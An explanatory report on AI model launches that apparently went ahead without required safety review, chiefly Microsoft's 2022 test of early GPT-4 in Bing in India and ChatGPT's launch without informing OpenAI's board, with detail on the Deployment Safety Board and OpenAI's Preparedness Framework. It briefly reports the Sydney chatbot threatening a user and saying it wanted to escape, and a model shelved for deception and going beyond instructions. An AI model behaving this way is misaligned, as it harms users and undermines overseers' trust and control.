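# AI model launches that went ahead without required internal safety review

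## What review must a model pass before launch, and what counts as skipping it?

Before releasing a model, AI developers test it for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. They also test the safeguards meant to block access to those abilities. At companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), a committee or an executive then reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

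A safety review is required when a contract, company policy, public commitment or law obliges the developer to complete it before launch. A developer that launches without completing it has skipped it. In one of the two best-known disputes, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, reportedly tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in the Bing search engine in India. In the other, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board. In both cases, it is easier to establish that the launch took place than which rule applied to it.

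### What counts as a launch

A launch makes a model, or a changed version of it, available to people outside the developer. This includes a small trial on real users as well as a public debut, though companies often see trials as part of the safety work. In its account of how it prepared Bing Chat, Microsoft (2023) listed an "incremental release strategy" among its safety measures, because a small release let it fix problems before a wider one. A small trial does limit how many people encounter the model's faults, but those people use a version that the company has not finished fixing. A team that sees the trial as a safety measure may never ask whether the trial itself needs clearance.

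Releases through a partner add a second complication. OpenAI (2023) stated that it shared the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore put an OpenAI model into its own products. The same model could launch from two companies on two dates, and clearance for one launch would not automatically cover the other.

Changes to a model that is already out can also require review. The most detailed public rule on this is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it or adding major features, if the earlier safety reports no longer fit. Minor updates are exempt unless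 they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

The general test for requiring a full review is whether a deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Somebody has to make that judgement before the review begins, and if they wrongly decide there is no such chance, the review does not happen.

### Where the duty comes from

A contract gives another party, such as a business partner or a state, the right to complain. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

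Company policy is easier to change than law because the company can rewrite it. Public commitments fall between the two. They are voluntary, but outsiders can check whether a company keeps them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft made alongside fifteen other AI labs. Legal requirements came after both, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to try to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

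The law is little help in determining what review the launches of 2022 and 2023 required. Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up their joint review "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same." If those launches broke a rule, it was most likely one the companies had set for themselves.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI run together, was responsible for that joint review. The fullest public descriptions are in two statements, both dated 26 October 2023, that the companies prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit.

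The companies established the DSB's processes in 2021. As Microsoft described it, they had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Bing was a downstream deployment because it was a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model. For each review, staff prepared documents, which Microsoft called "detailed artefacts", recording how the two companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These included results from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The review also included an effort to discover what the model could do.

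Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product rather than the bare model. A Bing feature built on GPT-4 therefore had to pass both reviews. Microsoft has kept up its own process since. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Microsoft, 2025) describes pre-deployment oversight of every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models.

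The two 2023 statements differ on how much power the DSB had. Microsoft described thresholds that trigger a review, while OpenAI wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold." A company that held the review and then launched over the reviewers' objections would have broken the rule as OpenAI worded it, but might have technically complied with Microsoft's version. Both versions bind Microsoft as well as OpenAI, and both require the DSB to act before the launch.

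OpenAI added that the DSB dealt only with deployment, not with decisions to train a model. It also called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment", which implies that no earlier release, including ChatGPT, required DSB review. Microsoft's statement mentions reviews of "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The two accounts are consistent if the other models came later, or if the DSB also reviewed earlier models that did not require it.

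In these statements, neither company named the DSB's members, gave its voting rule, put a figure on the thresholds or explained who decided whether a model had crossed one. The missing voting rule is the most serious gap. If one member could consent on behalf of the whole DSB, a launch that looks uncleared may have been cleared. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single objection from either company should have stopped the launch.

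It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Both companies wrote in 2023 that they expected the arrangement to evolve, and OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 frameworks describe its release decisions without mentioning the DSB. The omission suggests that the DSB may have ended but does not show that it did, because both documents cover OpenAI's own procedures. A joint arrangement with Microsoft could continue under a contract that neither document had to describe.

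The DSB reviewed particular models and was separate from OpenAI's board. The board consisted of the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, who oversaw the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive, as they did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Telling one body about a launch did not inform the other.

### Who reviews OpenAI's releases now

OpenAI's current system dates from December 2023, when it announced an advisory group to study safety reports. The company calls this group the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Executives would make the decisions and the board could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

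Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the SAG.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper testing before it makes up its mind.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the SAG assesses whether the protections reduce the risk enough.
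4. The SAG makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The SAG has limited independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the SAG's participation. A chief executive who releases a model against the SAG's advice, or without waiting for it, has therefore not clearly broken the procedure. Releasing a covered model that had never gone through the automated tests would break it, as would releasing a model above the "High" threshold without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. However, the chief executive also has the final say on how much remaining risk to accept.

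The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the executives. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) said that it oversees major model releases and can delay them. In September 2024 the company made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its independence is open to question, since every member also sat on the board, according to Heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*.

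The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit has eight directors and that the for-profit company has the same ones except Kolter, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. So seven of the eight people who can reverse a release on safety grounds are also directors of the company seeking to release the model.

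These arrangements may change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This suggests that internal tests can now stop a release.

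### Five ways a review can fail

People use "skipped safety review" to describe several different events. Strictly, a company bypasses review only when it releases a model to people outside the company before reviewers finish a required review and approve the launch. Proving this requires the text of the rule, the date of approval, if any, and the date someone outside the company first used the model.

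A claimed exemption is harder to judge. Someone decides that the launch does not need a review, perhaps because the model falls below the threshold or differs too little from a version that has already passed. This counts as skipping review only if the decision is wrong. In that case users get an unreviewed model, just as they would after an open breach, but the company may have no failed review on file. It therefore matters who decides. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG settles doubtful cases, so a product team that exempts itself has made a decision that belongs to the SAG.

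A false report of approval occurs when someone tells colleagues or directors, dishonestly or by mistake, that reviewers have cleared a launch when they have not. People who might have objected then have no reason to. If the launch goes ahead because of the report, it also counts as a launch before approval. The report does harm even when the launch is months away, because directors who heard it will plan their oversight as if the model had been cleared.

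Sometimes a company completes the review paperwork but cuts the review short or overrules it. Reviewers who get a few days for work that needs weeks will miss things, so their approval is weak evidence about the model. An overruled review may have been thorough, but it doesn't change the launch. Whether either practice breaks a rule depends on the developer's policy. Rushing is unlikely to violate a policy that sets no minimum testing time, and a policy that makes the reviewers advisory, as OpenAI's does, allows the chief executive to overrule them.

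The last failure is not informing the governing board. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the company routinely kept directors uninformed about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Directors cannot use their power to delay or reverse a launch if they do not know about it.

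Launching a model without telling the board counts as skipping review only if a rule required the board's consent. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The email shows that Altman planned such a rule, but not that it was ever added to the bylaws or that anyone would have thought a chatbot dangerous enough to fall under it.

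### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for these failures varies widely in quality. A company's own admission is usually the best available, since a company has little reason to confess to something it did not do. But admissions tend to be narrow. A company may confirm that a test took place without saying whether it needed approval.

Sworn testimony comes next, because the witness risks prosecution for lying and faces questions from the other side's lawyers. But witnesses can swear only to what they knew. A director can establish that nobody told her about a launch, but she is a much weaker witness on whether engineers in another company had sent their forms to the DSB.

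Documents that reporters have seen can be more reliable than memory because somebody wrote them at the time and often dated them. However, readers depend on the reporter's choice of passages, and one email seldom shows whether a later one corrected it. Accounts from anonymous insiders are weaker still, because an outsider cannot tell whether the source witnessed the events or heard about them from someone with a grudge. Agreement among several sources helps only if they did not all get the story from the same person.

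A lawyer's assertion ranks lowest because lawyers speak for a client and are not under oath. A claim built into a lawyer's question becomes evidence only if the witness accepts it. For example, in the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk's lawyer put to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, an old remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", as possible proof that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that the remark had been about technology, Courthouse News reported.

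The claims in a single case often have different grades. The company may admit the launch, the missing approval may rest on testimony, and the claim that someone hid it on purpose may come only from a lawyer. Each claim needs its own grade, because strong evidence of the launch doesn't show that anyone hid the missing approval.

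## What happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India?

In 2022 Microsoft let members of the public in India use a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had not yet announced the model and, by several accounts, the DSB had not reviewed it. When a former OpenAI employee described the test to a newspaper in 2024, Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then admitted it. The admission does not establish who at Microsoft decided on the test or who at OpenAI knew about it.

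### Sydney before GPT-4

Microsoft was testing chatbots on Indian users well over a year before it had GPT-4. In a statement that Semafor published in February 2023, the company said it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Microsoft code-named the feature Sydney. The earliest tests cannot have broken the DSB's rules, because Microsoft and OpenAI did not set up its processes until 2021.

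Microsoft also ran tests outside India. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year". Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, believed that Indonesia was one of them.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and gave Microsoft access to it that summer. Microsoft opened its new GPT-4-based Bing to the public on 7 February 2023. Any GPT-4 test in India in 2022 therefore happened in the second half of the year, when Sydney was already live.

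This may help to explain how the test went ahead without review. Microsoft could have swapped GPT-4 into a trial that was already running, and engineers who had worked on Sydney since 2020 might not have thought of the swap as a launch. This is a guess that Microsoft has never confirmed. It would not excuse the company, because a new model above the capability threshold needed its own review even if the product around it stayed the same.

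### The complaint of 23 November 2022

A week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes the exchange. Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that its behaviour might be reported, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt".

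Another user wrote on Microsoft's forum that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", Semafor reported. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether the post was about Bing.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them when asked. But the date of the post is a good reason to believe they were. In November 2022, the new Bing had not launched and the press had not written about its hostile replies, so someone inventing the exchange would have had to guess both the code name and the style of the replies that made Sydney notorious three months later.

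### What Microsoft said in early 2023

Microsoft first released the new Bing to a limited set of users, and within days some of them were posting disturbing conversations with it. The New York Times put one on its front page, in which the chatbot told the paper's technology columnist, Kevin Roose, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may have been true, but Gupta had already encountered them outside the lab.

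Schmidt drew attention to Gupta's post on 20 February. Parakhin had written that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" from the earlier markets. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

When asked about India, Microsoft's spokespeople referred to "earlier models". On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023), Microsoft said that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4. The new Bing had launched publicly on 7 February, five weeks before the announcement.

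In these two statements, Microsoft did not mention that GPT-4 had also been used in the Indian tests, the one fact that would have raised the question of DSB approval. Both statements were technically true, since the Indian tests did begin with earlier models and the preview had used GPT-4 for five weeks. But a reader who put them together would conclude that Indian users had tested older models and that GPT-4 first reached the public in February 2023.

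### The denial and the reversal

The matter became public on 4 June 2024, when The New York Times published an article by Roose about OpenAI employees who thought the company reckless. One of them, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said that Microsoft had tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India without the DSB's approval. His account gave strong reason to investigate, but it was weak proof because he was repeating what others had told him.

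Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. If true, this would have answered the whole complaint, because nobody would have needed the DSB's approval for a model that never ran in India.

Microsoft then withdrew the denial. The earliest dated public record of this is a letter of 8 August 2024 from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to Sam Altman (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had at first denied the testing, "before reversing course" after the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny. They cited only Roose's article for the reversal. This suggests that the newspaper added Microsoft's correction to the article after publication. The reversal therefore came between 4 June and 8 August 2024, probably early in that period.

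Microsoft reversed its false denial within about nine weeks, but some later coverage misdates the reversal. Madhyamam placed it after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, about twenty months after Warren and Trahan had written about the reversal. That chronology would mean Microsoft stood by the denial for almost two years.

In their letter, Warren and Trahan paraphrased Microsoft's reversal in two different ways instead of quoting it. In a question to Altman, they wrote of Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early GPT-4 in India before the model had safety approval. Read literally, this means that Microsoft conceded both the use of GPT-4 and the missing approval. Earlier in the letter, however, they reported the missing approval as a fact from Roose's article, and described Microsoft as denying and then conceding only that the testing had occurred.

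Microsoft admitted that it ran GPT-4 in India. It may also have admitted that it had no approval, but a paraphrase by two critics of the industry is not enough to establish that. The letter is also imprecise about the DSB, which it calls "OpenAI's safety board" although Microsoft and OpenAI ran it jointly. That description makes the episode look like a breach of another company's rules, when Microsoft had helped to write them.

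It is not publicly known why Microsoft issued a false denial. Shaw may have repeated the company's 2023 line about "earlier models" without checking it, or someone may have misled him or chosen to mislead the newspaper. Even the innocent explanation reflects poorly on Microsoft, because it means the company made a firm public statement about which model it had given users without first checking the logs, where it could have found the answer.

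### What OpenAI's board heard

OpenAI's board learned of the test by accident, according to a passage from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who was then a director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. She did not. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the directors.

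The employee's choice of word shows that at least one person inside OpenAI regarded the test as a violation well before a lawsuit or newspaper article could have encouraged that view. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored."

Whether Altman deliberately kept the test from the board is harder to say, because that depends on whether he knew about it. Windows Central, summarising an earlier report on Altman's dismissal, wrote that he attended the meeting and still did not share the information, which implies that he had it. It also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. There is good evidence that Altman did not tell the board, but not of his motive, because nobody has published a dated message showing when he first heard about the test.

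Altman's failure to tell the directors was also separate from the missing review. No published rule required him to report every DSB lapse to them. But they oversaw the company's safety work, and they would plainly have wanted to know that a partner had used OpenAI's most capable model without clearance. If told, they could have asked how Microsoft got around the DSB and what would stop it from doing so again.

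### Campbell's testimony

The case came up on 7 May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. She was one of three witnesses that day who suggested the company was failing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

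Her view of the risk deserves some weight because it did not help Musk's lawyers, who had called her and would have preferred a witness who said that the test had endangered people. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Her willingness to make concessions to both sides makes her more believable on the main point.

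### What is still uncertain

Microsoft's admission and Campbell's testimony both concern GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India, but the magazine was probably using the name its readers would recognise. If the phrase were literally true, the case would be much weaker, because ChatGPT launched on an older model, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has described GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for DSB review.

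"An early version" could mean many things. After training GPT-4, OpenAI spent about six months using human feedback to improve the model's behaviour before releasing it in March 2023. A version that ran in India in 2022 cannot have fully benefited from that work. Microsoft may have added its own training or filters, but it has not said what, if anything, it added in India.

It is also unproven that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The date fits, and the replies resemble those of the February Bing, which ran on GPT-4. But Microsoft had been running older models under the same code name, and older chatbots could be abusive too. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than a day because of its racist and sexist posts. GPT-4 is the likelier source of the replies, but only Microsoft's records could confirm it.

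Microsoft has not said how many people used GPT-4 in the test. Parakhin's "several markets" refers to Sydney as a whole, and most of the year he described came before Microsoft had GPT-4. The GPT-4 test could have reached a few hundred people or many more, so calling it small is an assumption.

Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead. It also reported that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both could be true if a junior employee gave the advice and told no one senior. But the claim about OpenAI's advice closely resembles a better-documented warning about Bing's public launch in 2023, and Madhyamam may have confused the two. It also misdated Microsoft's reversal, so its report alone is not enough to establish that OpenAI advised against the test.

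If OpenAI did object beforehand, that reflects worse on both companies. Microsoft would have overridden its partner's objection as well as skipping the review, and OpenAI would have known about the test early enough to take it to the DSB.

No public account identifies who authorised the test. Parakhin spoke for the project in 2023, but this does not show that he approved the switch to GPT-4 or knew that it lacked clearance. It is also unclear whether Microsoft carried out its own product review, which it required in addition to the DSB's. If it did, the reviewers should have noticed that the DSB's approval was missing; otherwise, the test skipped both reviews.

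The employee who spoke to McCauley knew about the test by the time of the board meeting, and the word "breach" suggests that colleagues had already discussed it. Anything further about when OpenAI's managers knew is inference. They could have asked Microsoft to stop the test if they learned of it while it was running, but afterwards they could only have reported it. Hilton's remark is consistent with either timing.

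The DSB probably approved GPT-4 at some point. Microsoft told the UK government in October 2023 that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through the joint review. The company gave no date, so the review could have come before the February launch of Bing, before OpenAI's release in March, or later. It is also unclear which version the reviewers examined. Approval after the Indian test would cover later launches but could not make the test compliant, because the review had to come first.

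### OpenAI's warning about the public launch of Bing

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. This warning concerned the February 2023 launch and is separate from the Indian case, though both involve Microsoft, Bing and an unreleased GPT-4. According to a summary by the news agency IANS in the Lokmat Times (2023), OpenAI told Microsoft that reducing the model's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* gave much the same account, but both articles rely on the Journal's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

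OpenAI's staff could have warned Microsoft that the chatbot was unreliable and still voted in the DSB to let it launch, or they could have given the warning outside the DSB. OpenAI said the DSB approved deployment decisions by either company, so an objection there should have carried more force than informal advice. Microsoft was able to ignore the warning, which suggests that OpenAI either never pressed the point in the DSB or could not block a launch on its own. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the DSB's voting rule.

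The allegations about the two episodes also differ. Microsoft allegedly ran the India test without the review, whereas in February 2023 it allegedly disregarded good advice, which may have been unwise without breaking any rule.

OpenAI was worried about strange responses, and Microsoft's forum already had examples of them from India. If Microsoft's staff had found Gupta's post before the launch, they would have had a user's evidence as well as OpenAI's warning. Parakhin's remarks indicate that the team did not know the post existed.

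### Did the test do any harm?

The best defence of Microsoft is that very little happened. The public evidence of harm to users consists of some unpleasant messages. Campbell, a safety specialist with no reason to protect Microsoft, did not think the model very dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public a few months later, and it caused no catastrophe. Microsoft also argues that limited trials reveal faults early.

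Most of this is right about the outcome, but it is much less persuasive as a reason for having skipped the review. Part of the DSB's job was to find out what a new model could do, and in 2022 GPT-4 was the most capable model that either company had. Microsoft could not have known that the model was safe enough to skip the review without doing much of the review's work. Its engineers may have tested the model thoroughly and had good grounds for confidence, but in that case they could have shown the DSB their results with little extra effort.

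The argument for limited trials also depends on somebody reading the feedback. Users in India sent written reports of a serious fault, but a representative failed to understand them, and the executive in charge later said that nobody had complained. Microsoft then launched a chatbot with the same fault to a larger audience, so the trial failed as a safety test.

Thezvi argues that the episode did longer-lasting harm by putting the idea of Sydney permanently into the training data of later models. Developers train models on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal of writing about a hostile chatbot of that name, and a model can pick up a character from such text. This is plausible, but the Indian test can have contributed little to it directly, because hardly anyone read the forum posts before February 2023 and nearly all the writing about Sydney followed the public launch.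 The test is relevant here only because it was a missed chance to fix the chatbot before it became famous.

Campbell's point about precedent does not depend on the test having hurt anyone. The Indian test came just as the DSB was starting work. If Campbell is right, Microsoft, one of the two companies that wrote the rule, gave the model to users without waiting for approval the first time the rule applied. Nobody has reported any resulting penalty or change of procedure. A product manager who saw this would have had reason to think a team could get DSB approval after release. That habit did limited damage with a model as manageable as GPT-4, but the companies had set up the DSB with more dangerous models in mind, and for those a review after release could come too late.

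## Did the launch of ChatGPT skip a required review?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's forum. Several of OpenAI's directors learned of the launch only afterward. This does not prove that ChatGPT came out without a safety review, because telling the board about a launch is separate from getting safety approval for it.

Notifying directors of a launch gives them the chance to ask questions or object, and a one-line email is enough. Approval means reviewers have examined a particular model's test results and agreed to its release. A company can do either without the other. An email from Altman to the directors the night before would not have made ChatGPT any better tested, and the launch would still have surprised them after a thorough safety review if nobody had told them about it.

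### What the directors knew

Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, made the complaint public in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024) quoted her in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

Toner later gave the same account under oath, in a deposition recorded in 2025 and shown to the jury in Musk's lawsuit on 6 May 2026. She said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). This did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

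Two other former directors support her. Heath (2026) reported in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* that Tasha McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to inform the board before the release was one of the incidents that led to his firing. Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that she and all the other directors had objected strongly to "that whole massive thing" going ahead without the board being told. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company.

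Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) dated the board's concern to the time when OpenAI was preparing the release, which would mean the directors knew about the launch in advance. But her phrase "that whole massive thing" reads much more like a complaint made after the launch, since few people would have called ChatGPT massive before it came out.

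None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman, so they have a reason to justify that decision. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers spent much of her cross-examination on contradictions between her testimony and her old messages. But all three women agree on a point that Altman could have rebutted with a single email, and no such email has appeared.

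The complaint is that the people running OpenAI did not tell the directors who worked elsewhere, whose job included checking on them, about the launch. Saying "the board was not informed" is slightly too broad, because Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) were also directors.

### What Altman and the later board replied

Altman gave his fullest reply in an interview after Toner's podcast appearance. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay that goes through her claims one by one, transcribes his reply. Altman said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release and had not expected what followed, and that it had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan".

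Altman did not make clear which product the plan covered. He next said that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for about eight months, then that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually. Toner testified that the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. They may therefore have heard a good deal about GPT-4 but nothing about a chatbot that ran on an older model, in which case Altman's account and Toner's are both true.

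Altman also said that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, without saying which events. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. He did not claim in either answer that he had told the directors about ChatGPT.

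OpenAI's later board defended Sam Altman. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, first said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Taylor and a fellow director, Larry Summers, then said that ChatGPT had been a research project and that OpenAI had released the model behind it, GPT-3.5, eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

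They also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This answers well the claim that the directors fired Altman because ChatGPT was dangerous, but Toner had not made that claim. She had complained that the board could not do its job without information. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board only after the firing, explained why managers might have thought the launch too minor to mention, but did not say that anyone had mentioned it. OpenAI kept WilmerHale's full report private, and the summary it published does not discuss ChatGPT. If the lawyers checked what Altman had told the directors about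 the launch, the result is not public.

### Did a rule require him to tell them?

The board certainly had the power to intervene. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described its for-profit arm as "subject to the control of the OpenAI, Inc. board", meaning the nonprofit's directors. But that does not show when the chief executive had to report to them. The filing also quotes passages about the organisation's purpose from the nonprofit's founding certificate and its charter, but these contain no rule about giving notice of releases or getting consent for them.

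No bylaw, board resolution or policy requiring either has become public. Even if OpenAI adopted the bylaw that Altman described to Musk in 2015, few people would have applied it to a chatbot running on a model that customers had been using since March.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* treats this gap as the main weakness in Toner's complaint. The essay accepts that directors learned of the launch from Twitter, but argues that this would be a big deal only if Altman had broken a specific rule or expectation the board had set. That is a fair way to judge whether he broke a rule, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the board's oversight was working, because directors who do not hear about launches may not realise they need a rule about them.

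Toner's lack of surprise fits her claim that Altman habitually kept information from the board, but it also suggests that the directors had tolerated this, which makes it harder to argue that he broke an understanding in November 2022. If Zilis is right that the whole board then complained, Altman knew from that point on that directors wanted to hear about major launches, and any later failure to tell them is harder to excuse. It is unclear whether the board ever turned its complaint into a written requirement.

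Altman did write to the board about at least one other planned release that autumn. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an email Altman sent to directors on 1 October 2022, which became a trial exhibit. In it, Altman said he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a rival, released something similar. He promised more discussion at the next board meeting. ChatGPT came out two months later and ran on a stronger model than the one in the email.

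There was a reason to treat the two releases differently. A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, but OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off. Releasing a downloadable model was also a question of strategy, which boards normally consider. The email therefore doesn't prove that directors should have expected the same notice about ChatGPT, though it does show that giving notice would have taken little effort.

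### What safety review did ChatGPT have?

The DSB probably did not have to approve ChatGPT. OpenAI counted GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for DSB review, and ChatGPT ran on an older model. OpenAI said this only eleven months after ChatGPT launched, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing the threshold for review. Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what the threshold was.

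However, the evidence from the lawsuit fits OpenAI's account. McCauley's deposition covers six incidents behind the firing. The three that concern safety-board review all involve versions of GPT-4. One is the test in India, and the other two are disputed statements about later GPT-4 releases. The only question about ChatGPT was whether Altman had failed to inform the board. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so they would have had good reason to bring up a missing safety approval for its most famous product if they had found one.

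The DSB may have reviewed ChatGPT voluntarily, but nothing public shows that it did. Toner testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so a review that early might not have been thorough.

OpenAI's own risk analysis is a better candidate for a required review. Warren and Trahan cite a March 2022 post in which OpenAI listed "pre-deployment risk analysis" as part of its approach to releasing models. They treat this as a standard practice and part of a public commitment to safety. If they are right, OpenAI should have done such an analysis for ChatGPT. No such analysis is public, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't do one, since companies usually keep such documents private.

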